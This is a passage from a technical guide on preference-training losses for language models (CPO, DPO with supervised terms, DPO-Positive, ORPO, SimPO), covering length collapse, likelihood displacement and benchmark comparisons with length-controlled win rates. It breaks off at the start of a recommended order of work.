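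The same two models selected the training data and scored the results, so Xu and colleagues asked four bilingual speakers to rate 400 Chinese sentences translated into English. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. BLEU, which counts overlap with the human reference, fell from 31.87 to 27.03 for translations from English. Xu and colleagues attribute such disagreements to BLEU penalising good translations that use different wording. None of these scores measures length directly, and translation is an easy test of length because the source sentence largely determines how long the output should be.

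### Summed log-probabilities without a reference

The preference part of CPO's objective compares summed log-probabilities without a reference model. It is the loss used in the SimPO section's example, which pairs a 20-token response with a log-probability of −20 and a 200-token response with a log-probability of −160. The table gives this loss and its gradient weight for that pair before any training, alongside SimPO's.

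| Preference loss | Short response chosen: loss, weight | Long response chosen: loss, weight |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, β = 0.1 | 0.000001, 0.000001 | 14.0, 1.00 |
| CPO, β = 0.01 | 0.22, 0.20 | 1.62, 0.80 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.62, 0.80 | 1.04, 0.65 |

With β = 0.1, only the supervised term trains on the pair when the short response is chosen. When the long response is chosen, the pair keeps a weight above one half until the difference between the log-probabilities has shifted by 140. Until then, training lowers the probability of the short response, including its end-of-sequence token.

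The preference part of CPO therefore favours longer answers, as SimPO usually did without its averaging. This gives some protection against length collapse, but only by discarding information about quality from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. The imbalance is smaller with a lower β and largely disappears when the two responses have similar lengths.

Combining CPO with SimPO means using SimPO's mean log-probabilities and target margin in the preference part and keeping CPO's supervised term. As the last row shows, both kinds of pair then count. This removes CPO's bias towards long responses, but it also restores the full influence of a consistent preference for short ones. The supervised term, which SimPO lacks, rewards keeping the chosen response probable in absolute terms.

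The supervised term's weight also has to change. With β = 2 and a 200-token response, SimPO's gradient has a coefficient of at most 0.01 on each token. At weight 1, CPO's summed term would have a coefficient of 1, at least 100 times as large, while a length-averaged term would have a coefficient of 0.005.

### What the term does during training

Adding the length-averaged supervised term from Qian's essay experiment to DPO, with weight w, leaves the downward push on each rejected token at β · σ(−βΔ) but raises the upward push on each chosen token to β · σ(−βΔ) + w/|y_c|. With β = 0.1, w = 1 and a chosen response of 200 tokens, the preference loss initially contributes 0.05 to the upward push and the supervised term contributes 0.005. When Δ reaches 50, the preference loss contributes only 0.0007, while the supervised term still contributes 0.005, about seven times as much.

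The supervised term raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token where the chosen response ends, so the model learns to stop there. At each earlier position, the term raises the probability of the chosen response's next token, which makes stopping early less likely. The term can therefore help prevent responses from becoming too short.

In the hypothetical example from the discussion of displacement, raising the stopping probability from 0.5% to 2% lowered the DPO loss by 0.14 and the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response by 1.6. A summed term cancels this reduction in loss at a weight of about 0.09, while an averaged term would need a weight of about 17. This comparison understates the averaged term's effect because it considers a single shift and ignores the many later steps on which the preference weight has faded. In Qian's essay experiment, an averaged term with a weight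 of only 0.1 roughly doubled the collapsed length.

Weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if both sum or both average. The table shows the push on each chosen token.

| Source of the push | 20-token response | 200-token response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at the start, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Averaged term, weight 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Summed term, weight 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
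| Summed term, weight 1 (CPO) | 1 | 1 |

When a dataset contains both short and long responses, averaging the supervised term over each response's tokens may make the model more likely to stop early. Summing the term instead gives every token equal weight, so long responses dominate.

### Reasoning problems

The clearest evidence for adding a supervised term to DPO comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on problems with known answers. On GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, from which they made ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO and a length-averaged supervised term, then repeated the process with the new model, using the previous round's model as the reference.

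| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO + supervised term, first round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO + supervised term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

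The first-round figures are the fair comparison with DPO, since both methods used the same pairs. The supervised term added 11 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, but only 2 on ARC-Challenge. Running SFT before DPO did not match these gains. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, especially after SFT, while DPO with the term raised it. SFT alone raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones, which may explain why it fell short.

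Displacement is a more likely explanation than the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is that a chosen solution may differ too much from the model's own writing for DPO to teach the model to produce it. The guide's explanation does not fit this experiment well, because the model had written nearly all the chosen solutions itself.

Pang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 for the supervised term and settled on 1, with β = 0.1, but do not report a score for each weight. They acknowledge that the term may be unnecessary when the pairs come from other models, and that they did not test open-ended instructions. Accuracy on these problems does not show whether the term changed the length of the solutions.

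A fall in the probability of chosen responses does not always require a supervised term. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO, trained over several rounds, whose performance improved while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. The final method still includes an averaged supervised term as a precaution against rapid changes in the model's output.

### The argument from over-optimisation

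Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the supervised term from a worst-case argument about errors in the reward. They look for the model that does best under a pessimistic reward, which fits the comparisons reasonably well but scores the model's own responses as low as possible relative to some baseline responses.

The derivation then follows DPO's.

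1. Under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, one can swap the order of the problem, fixing the reward first and then finding the best model for it.
2. For a fixed reward r, the best model's average reward minus its KL penalty is β · log Z(x), with Z(x) as in DPO's derivation. The pessimistic objective subtracts the reward of a baseline response y_b, which leaves β · log Z(x) − r(x, y_b).
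3. Writing the reward through the optimal model turns this into −β · log(π(y_b | x) / π_ref(y_b | x)). The reference model is fixed, so the only part that training can change is −β · log π(y_b | x).

When the chosen responses are the baseline, the objective is DPO plus a summed supervised term with weight ηβ, where η sets the degree of pessimism. Liu and colleagues point out that β only scales the gradient from a pair, whereas η changes its direction.

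The shortfall from a target model provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, provided that the data cover that model's responses. The guarantee is loose in practice because it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. The guarantee also applies to the exact optimum of the objective, not to a training run that stops early.

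Their illustration resembles the earlier example with three responses, but has only one comparison, in which a beats b. After DPO, the model may give the unjudged response c half the time, whereas with the supervised term it always gives a. The supervised term therefore guards against displacement but does not, by itself, preserve variety.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, using η = 0.005. The chosen responses kept higher log-probabilities than under DPO.

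| Measure | Mistral: DPO, with term | Gemma: DPO, with term |
|---|---|---|
| Direct win rate against DPO | –, 56.0% | –, 54.0% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.28, 7.38 | 7.69, 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.15%, 23.28% | 15.36%, 15.51% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 17.27%, 21.01% | 13.69%, 13.85% |

The gains are small. The direct comparisons used 150 examples each, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral model's raw win rate rose by 3.7 points and its length-controlled win rate by 2.1. This suggests that the supervised term made its answers somewhat longer, though Liu and colleagues do not report lengths. The Gemma results show no such gap.

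### DPO-Positive

A supervised term keeps pulling even if the chosen response is already more probable than it was before training. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), acts only when the chosen response has lost probability. Write a for the chosen response's log-ratio between the trained model and the reference. The loss is

L = −log σ(β · (Δ − λ · max(0, −a)))

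where λ sets the size of the penalty. When a is zero or more, this is ordinary DPO. Take the earlier pair with log-ratios of −10 and −40, which nearly satisfies ordinary DPO at β = 0.1. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive subtracts 5 · 10 = 50 from Δ = 30, which makes the margin −20 and the loss 2.13. Until the chosen response recovers, the upward push on it is six times the downward push on the rejected one.

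The penalty also discourages the shift in stopping probability from the earlier example. With any λ above about 1.9, the penalty for the fall in the chosen response's probability would outweigh the gain in Δ. The penalty is zero once the chosen response is at least as probable as it is under the reference model, so DPO-Positive encourages imitation of the chosen text less than a supervised term does.

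Displacement is a particular danger in mathematics, where two solutions may differ by a single token. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct token and 0.05 to the wrong one, a difference of 2.8 in natural log probability. If the reference model gave both tokens equal probability, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.28 and the gradient weight is 0.43, so DPO still pushes the wrong token down almost as hard as at the start. Raising β would make the weight shrink sooner on these pairs, but perhaps too soon on pairs with little overlap.

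Mao and colleagues instead propose a loss whose push against a rejected token weakens as the token becomes less likely. If the token's probability falls from 0.2 under the reference model to 0.02, the gradient on its logit drops from 0.8 to 0.08, whereas with an ordinary log-likelihood it would rise to 0.98. On chat benchmarks, their method performed about as well as DPO and SimPO, and it harmed reasoning less.

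### The cost of a large weight

As w grows, the objective approaches SFT on the chosen responses, and the benefit of comparing them with rejected responses disappears. On GSM8K, accuracy would fall from 73.1% back towards 65.2%. In Qian's essays, the larger of the two weights restored length but lost the improvement in style. The supervised term can also narrow style if one model wrote all the chosen responses, because it trains the policy to reproduce that model's style.

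Mao and colleagues, citing comparisons by Meng and colleagues, say that supervised terms prevent collapse on mathematical data but do poorly on chat benchmarks. This difference is plausible because a correct solution is worth imitating, while the chosen response in a chat dataset may be only the better of two mediocre answers, and imitating it would limit the model to that quality. Xu and colleagues objected to SFT on reference translations for the same reason. But poor chat results are not inevitable, since Liu and colleagues found small gains with a much weaker term than CPO's.

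Recent guides present the averaged term as a standard option. Lambert gives Pang's formula and notes that the same term can be added when training a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives settings for Hugging Face's library that combine the DPO and SFT losses, each with a weight of 1. That matches Pang's choice for a large model on problems with checkable answers, so it is a doubtful default for open-ended writing. For open-ended writing, one could start with an SFT weight of 0.05 or 0.1 and increase it only if answers still get shorter or the chosen responses still lose too much probability.

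The library's reward plots can mislead anyone tuning these settings. In *DPOConfig*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, Kathi described SFT-loss runs in which a higher β raised the plotted rewards for chosen responses but left the model's outputs much the same. The SFT loss does not include β, but the library multiplies the log-ratios by β before plotting them as rewards, so the curves can rise without any change in the model.

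### When the chosen responses are short

If the chosen responses are short, the supervised term teaches the model to write short answers. When chosen responses are 20 tokens long and the model has the same probability of stopping at each token, the likelihood is highest when that probability is 5%. The term therefore discourages answers of one or two words, but it also pulls a model that used to write 200-token answers towards 20 tokens.

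The supervised term can use text other than the chosen responses. SLiC-HF, an early preference loss in the survey by Liu and colleagues, can apply its supervised term to responses from the original SFT dataset. Under the over-optimisation argument, the baseline can also be the initial model's own responses, although the experiments used the chosen ones. When the pairs favour brevity for reasons unrelated to quality, a developer could take examples of suitable length from either source, while the model still learns from the pairs which response is better. The preference loss would still favour shorter answers, so the supervised term's weight would need to be large enough to offset this.

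## ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) consists mostly of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for the rejected ones. It starts from a pretrained model and needs neither a separate SFT stage nor a reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced it in *ORPO* to reduce the computing resources that preference training needs and to correct a weakness of SFT. They did not aim to prevent short answers.

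They demonstrated the weakness on OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, by fine-tuning it on only the chosen responses from the Anthropic dialogues. The rejected responses also became more probable, sometimes more probable than the chosen ones, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt in similar language and the SFT loss has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected one. Pang and colleagues saw the same effect with correct and incorrect mathematics solutions.

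Earlier methods had already combined a ranking loss with SFT. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes RRHF, which ranks several responses by mean log-probability and adds a supervised term for the best one. ORPO adds the use of odds and the claim that a single stage of training is enough.

### The loss

ORPO gives each response a probability based on its mean log-probability:

P(y) = exp((1/|y|) · log π_θ(y | x))

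This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens, not the probability of the whole response. The odds are P/(1 − P), and the loss is

L = L_SFT − λ · log σ(log(odds(y_c) / odds(y_r)))

L_SFT is the usual supervised loss on the chosen response, here averaged over its tokens, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. The pair from the SimPO section, with mean log-probabilities of −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, gives the following:

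1. P is 0.449 for the chosen response and 0.368 for the rejected one.
2. The odds are 0.816 and 0.582.
3. The log odds ratio is 0.338, so the preference loss is −log σ(0.338) = 0.538.
4. With λ = 0.1, the total is 0.8 + 0.054 = 0.854, of which the supervised term makes up 94%.

The log odds ratio equals the difference between the two means, 0.2, plus log((1 − P(y_r)) / (1 − P(y_c))), which is 0.138 here. When P is small for both responses, this added log term is close to zero, and the preference term is almost the same as SimPO's loss with β = 1 and no target margin. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) assigns ORPO and SimPO the same canonical form, but the published losses differ because ORPO includes a supervised term and SimPO includes a target margin.

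### What one update does

The gradient of the preference term, before multiplying by λ, is

−δ · (∇log P(y_c) / (1 − P(y_c)) − ∇log P(y_r) / (1 − P(y_r)))

where δ = 1 / (1 + odds(y_c)/odds(y_r))

The weight δ works like the one in DPO and is 0.416 in the example. The table shows the size of the gradient of each part of the loss with respect to each response's mean log-probability.

| Part of the loss | Push up on the chosen response | Push down on the rejected response |
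|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | 1 | 0 |
| Preference term, λ = 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| Preference term, λ = 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

With λ = 0.1, the total upward push is about 16 times the downward push, whereas in DPO the two are equal.

Dividing by 1 − P strengthens the gradient more when a response is likely. The factor is 1.1 when P is 0.1 and 10 when P is 0.9. Hong and colleagues say instead that the division strengthens the gradient when a response is unlikely, which would help the model adapt quickly. Fast early learning is more likely to come from the supervised term.

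### Why ORPO uses odds

Hong and colleagues chose odds over a plain probability ratio because they expected the plain ratio to suppress rejected responses too strongly. In both versions, the preference loss falls to 0.127 when the log of the ratio reaches 2. The table shows how far the rejected response's P must fall to reach that point.

| P of the chosen response | P of the rejected response, plain ratio | P of the rejected response, odds ratio |
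|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 0.45 | 0.061 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.549 |

The odds ratio is much gentler than the plain probability ratio when the chosen response's tokens are already very probable, but the two are almost the same when they are not. In a test on UltraFeedback, training with the plain ratio quickly drove the rejected responses' mean log-probability below −4, while training with the odds ratio did so only once the model was overfitting. Hong and colleagues do not report whether the model trained with the plain ratio wrote worse answers.

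Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods separately and found no consistent difference between losses based on odds and those based on a reference model. The choice therefore mattered less than the ORPO paper claimed, but the comparison used models that had already gone through SFT. The original argument was about models that had not, so it remains largely untested.

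### The 2024 experiments

Hong and colleagues first trained OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the Anthropic dialogues and UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on the same data scored ORPO's answers higher than those of SFT models in 69% to 84% of comparisons. Against DPO, ORPO's win rate rose with model size, from 42% to 71% on the dialogues and from 49% to 58% on UltraFeedback.

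They then trained larger models on UltraFeedback and tested them on both versions of AlpacaEval. Version 1 compares a model's answers with an older OpenAI model's, and version 2 with GPT-4's.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | SFT, then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Official chat version (RLHF) | 71.3% | 5.0% |
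| Llama 2, 7B | ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | Zephyr β (SFT, then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | ORPO, cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

ORPO's large lead over DPO on Phi-2 is probably partly due to a poor baseline. The DPO runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate now common for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and lasted up to three epochs. With Llama 2, the team's own SFT and DPO models both produced text that nobody could evaluate. Zephyr, which another group had trained, is a stronger comparison. ORPO led it by about one point, and each score has a standard error of about one point.

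The ORPO paper reports no response lengths. Its appendix lists instructions that ask for brief or chatty answers, but gives no results for them. The AlpacaEval scores are raw win rates from a judge that tends to favour long answers, so they cannot show how ORPO affected length.

Hong and colleagues measured variety by sampling five answers to each of 160 prompts and comparing the answers' embeddings. The table converts their figures to D, the measure from the section on recognising collapse. A higher D means more variety.

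| Model | Repeated answers to one prompt: DPO, ORPO | Answers to different prompts: DPO, ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.40, 0.48 |
| Llama 2 | 0.11, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.49 |

When given the same prompt repeatedly, ORPO models produced more similar answers than DPO models did, but their answers to different prompts varied more. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO makes answers more specific to the instruction. They may be right, but the DPO models were the same weak baselines, and some of the variety in their repeated answers may have been errors. Without figures for the models before preference training, we cannot tell how much variety either method removed.

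### The weight of the preference term

Hong and colleagues also trained Mistral on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. With λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable. With λ = 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. With λ = 1, both became less probable, although the margin between them grew.

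The best Mistral models used λ = 0.1, at which the preference term did little to lower the probability of rejected responses, which was its original purpose. At λ = 1, the supervised term did not prevent likelihood displacement in Mistral, although in OPT-350M the same λ raised the probability of chosen responses about as much as SFT did. On MT-Bench, the λ = 1 Mistral model was better at role play and humanities questions than the λ = 0.1 model, but worse at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information.

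Later papers report different best values for λ. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used λ = 0.1 for its ORPO baseline, based on validation tests, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best single-stage results with λ = 1, the highest of the four values they tried. They also warn that some training libraries call this weight "beta", although it does not scale the margin as β does in DPO.

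### What a single stage saves and costs

ORPO needs no separate SFT stage. It also needs no reference model, which saves memory and halves the forward passes in each preference update. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most informative test of what ORPO loses in exchange. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways, some of which included a separate SFT stage on the chosen responses from the same dataset.

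| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its supervised term | 13.4% | 9.3% |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% |

Removing the supervised term from the preference stage raised the length-controlled win rate by almost 11 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the term may be redundant, because one can rewrite the preference loss as

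−log P(y_c) − log(1 − P(y_r)) + log(P(y_c)(1 − P(y_r)) + P(y_r)(1 − P(y_c)))

and its first part is already a supervised loss. But the last part can cancel that reward. The preference loss depends only on the odds ratio, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. A simpler explanation is that the supervised term keeps pulling the model back towards imitating the chosen responses, and imitation alone scored only 6.7%.

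DPO's raw score was 85% of its length-controlled score, compared with 70% for single-stage ORPO and 67% for SFT. These ratios suggest that ORPO's answers were shorter than DPO's and closer in length to the SFT model's, though the evidence is indirect.

The separate SFT stage need not use much data. In another experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on fractions of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, before preference training. With 5% to 10% of the data, the methods generally reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With less than that, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO's preference term, perhaps because their reference model adds stability.

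They also multiplied the log odds ratio by a coefficient β, and tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate by another 3.5 points. However, the two-stage version has no supervised term or reference model during preference training, so, like SimPO, it relies mainly on a low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷ in these runs) to limit drift.

### Protection against short answers

The stopping-probability example from the discussion of displacement shows why ORPO should resist length collapse. In that example, a shift towards earlier stopping lowered the DPO loss. In ORPO, if the two responses have mean token log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0, the same shift raises the supervised loss by 0.008 and lowers the preference loss by only 0.0015. Once the preference loss is weighted by λ, the increase is more than 50 times the decrease at λ = 0.1, and still about five times at λ = 1.

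This protection fails if the chosen responses are very short, as it does when a supervised term is added to DPO. A small λ gives the rejected responses little influence either way. ORPO also starts from a pretrained model, which has no established answer length to preserve, so the chosen responses largely determine how long the trained model's answers are.

In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) tested whether a model can learn length from its chosen responses. They added the length of the chosen response to each prompt as a requirement, measured in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimetres of print. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B missed the requested length by 108% on average. Three epochs of SFT reduced the error to 6.05%. Further training with DPO brought it down to 4.64%, and ORPO to 3.12%.

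ORPO was the only preference method that improved on SFT for all four kinds of requirement, but the model did not learn to follow requests for a specific number of words, which were absent from its training data. Schenke and Baumann applied ORPO after SFT, not as a single stage, and their prompts stated the target length. The result therefore shows that a model trained with ORPO can learn length from good examples, but not that ORPO prevents collapse when the pairs favour brevity.

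Style also depended on the source of the chosen responses. When ChatGPT wrote them, the trained model's answers moved closer to ChatGPT's. When Schenke and Baumann used the base model's own responses, the trained model's answers stayed as close to the reference answers as they were before training. ORPO is mostly imitation, so chosen responses that all come from one model are more likely to narrow style under ORPO than under an objective with a small supervised term.

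*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible remedy. The method measures how much each response differs from the others to the same prompt and includes that difference in the DPO and ORPO objectives, so the model learns more from good responses that are also unusual.

None of these experiments ran ORPO on pairs that had made DPO collapse. Qian's essays would be a good test, since the chosen essays were roughly normal length. ORPO would probably keep the model's essays near that length but might not improve their style, because its supervised part is far more dominant than the term that removed Qian's gains.

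## Choosing an objective and testing the trained model

Most comparisons of preference objectives rank them by win rate or benchmark accuracy. Hardly any of the models compared showed length collapse, so these rankings are of limited help to someone whose model has started writing short answers. The comparisons do show how much an objective's apparent lead depends on the starting model, the data and the tuning.

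### The SimPO paper's comparison

In 2024, Meng and colleagues trained the Base and Instruct versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with each of several methods. The Base models learned from UltraFeedback pairs and the Instruct models from pairs of their own responses. ORPO started from the same SFT models as the other methods, which worked better here than its usual single-stage training. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate and the average answer length.

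| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4%, 6.2%, 914 | 17.1%, 14.7%, 1,676 | 6.2%, 4.6%, 1,082 | 26.0%, 25.3%, 1,920 |
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5%, 1,477 | 26.8%, 24.9%, 1,808 | 18.2%, 15.5%, 1,585 | 40.3%, 37.9%, 1,883 |
| DPO with Park's penalty | 17.4%, 12.8%, 1,335 | 27.3%, 24.5%, 1,784 | 17.6%, 14.4%, 1,529 | 41.1%, 37.8%, 1,854 |
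| CPO | 9.8%, 8.9%, 1,827 | 23.8%, 28.8%, 3,245 | 12.3%, 13.7%, 2,495 | 28.9%, 32.2%, 2,166 |
| ORPO | 14.7%, 12.2%, 1,475 | 24.5%, 24.9%, 2,022 | 12.2%, 10.6%, 1,628 | 28.5%, 27.4%, 1,888 |
| SimPO | 21.4%, 20.8%, 1,868 | 32.1%, 34.8%, 2,193 | 22.0%, 20.3%, 1,795 | 44.7%, 40.5%, 1,825 |

SimPO had the highest win rates in all four settings. CPO produced the longest answers in three of them, as expected from a loss that compares summed log-probabilities without a reference model. Meng and colleagues report that CPO's answers were 50% longer than SimPO's on average, but their own figures for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give an average of about 26%. The paper also gives two different sets of win rates for CPO on Llama 3 Base, one of which (10.8% and 8.1%) appears to result from a mix-up between three methods.

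None of these models came close to length collapse, so the comparison can't show which method would prevent it. The largest fall in average length was 5%, or 15% on Arena-Hard, for Llama 3 Instruct trained with SimPO.

The ranking is very different on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama 3 Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training. Its score fell to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO, but only to 64.6% with ORPO and 67.4% with CPO, both of which include a supervised term. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO in a later version of the Llama 3 Instruct experiment, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

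That later version used a stronger reward model to pick the best and worst of the model's responses. The new labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 40.3% to 48.2%, a bigger gain than switching from DPO to SimPO gave on the original pairs. Meng and colleagues conclude that better data make the differences between methods smaller. This is true of the raw win rates, where DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5%, but the length-controlled gap grew slightly, from 4.4 points to 5.5, because SimPO's answers were shorter.

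Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but over wider ranges for some than for others. Counting the four learning rates they considered, DPO and CPO each had 12 possible combinations of settings, ORPO had 16, and SimPO and Park's penalty each had 48. A method with more combinations has more chances of a lucky score. If all the combinations were equally good and scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.3 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the lead, though a wider search might have helped DPO.

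### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A fair comparison requires similar tuning effort for each method, as in Gorbatovski and colleagues' 2025 comparison of methods applied after SFT. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a search that is easy to copy. The search first fixes the learning rate and tries seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. It then tests four learning rates with each method's two best settings, for a total of 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO.

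β means different things in different losses, so giving every method the same settings can make a comparison unfair. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) used β = 0.01 for all its baselines and γ = 10 for SimPO. With those values, the chosen response's mean log-probability would have to exceed the rejected one's by 1,000 before a pair's weight fell to one half, so every pair keeps almost full weight throughout training. Meng and colleagues used ratios of γ to β below 1, so a poor result at a ratio of 1,000 would be little evidence about SimPO.

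*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on GSM8K with shared code and data, using Qwen 2.5 chat models of four sizes. The table gives the share of problems solved in the required format.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
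| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO did worst at the three smaller model sizes and best at 7 billion parameters. Li used LoRA for the largest model and full training for the others, but a test of both methods at 3 billion parameters suggests that this difference didn't cause the reversal. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is only 2 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point. Formatting also affected the results. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% when the marking accepted other formats.

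Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because DPO's scores varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A variant would therefore have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to be significantly better, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant.

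SimPO also ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a γ/β ratio of 5, although its inventors recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. These settings may have hurt the smaller models, but SimPO used them at the largest size too and came first. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that β and γ are hard to set and replaces them with a single value calculated from the data.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO at many combinations of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the best combination would beat the one trained with the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the SFT model in an estimated 73.3%. The worst combinations made the model worse than it was after SFT.

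Good settings did not carry over reliably to other data. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best of nine combinations of settings on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance, but the results are still a good reason to treat published settings as a starting point.

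### What a length-controlled win rate estimates

The judge in AlpacaEval 2 tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline, a version of GPT-4. They fit this formula to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = σ(A + B · tanh(d/s) + C · h)

A is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length on a prompt, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. B measures how strongly length affects the judge, h is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and C allows the model's strength to vary with that difficulty. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. The length-controlled win rate is the average result over all 805 prompts with d set to zero, which removes the length term.

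For example, suppose a prompt has h = 0 and a model has A = −0.5 and B = 1. The model's predicted chance of winning is 57% if its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 22% if it is one standard deviation shorter. The length-controlled figure is 38% in both cases.

The correction works well for its purpose. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

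A good length-controlled win rate doesn't show that answers are long enough, because the correction removes the judge's penalty for short ones. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. The length-controlled rate fell to 12.2% when they added a safeguard that limits how much of a poor result the length term can explain.

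The estimate is also unreliable when a model never writes answers of the baseline's length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes this point about a model whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average and whose length-controlled score looked suspiciously high. The same problem would affect a collapsed model whose answers are all one sentence long, because the formula would have to extrapolate to longer answers with no evidence of how good they would be.

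The score also does not reflect a loss of variety. The benchmark uses one answer per prompt and judges each answer separately, so a model can score well even if its answers are very similar. Both win rates are therefore worth reporting, but only alongside the distribution of lengths and a measure of variety.

### An order of work

1. Audit the final preference pairs for differences in length and style, separately for each type of prompt.

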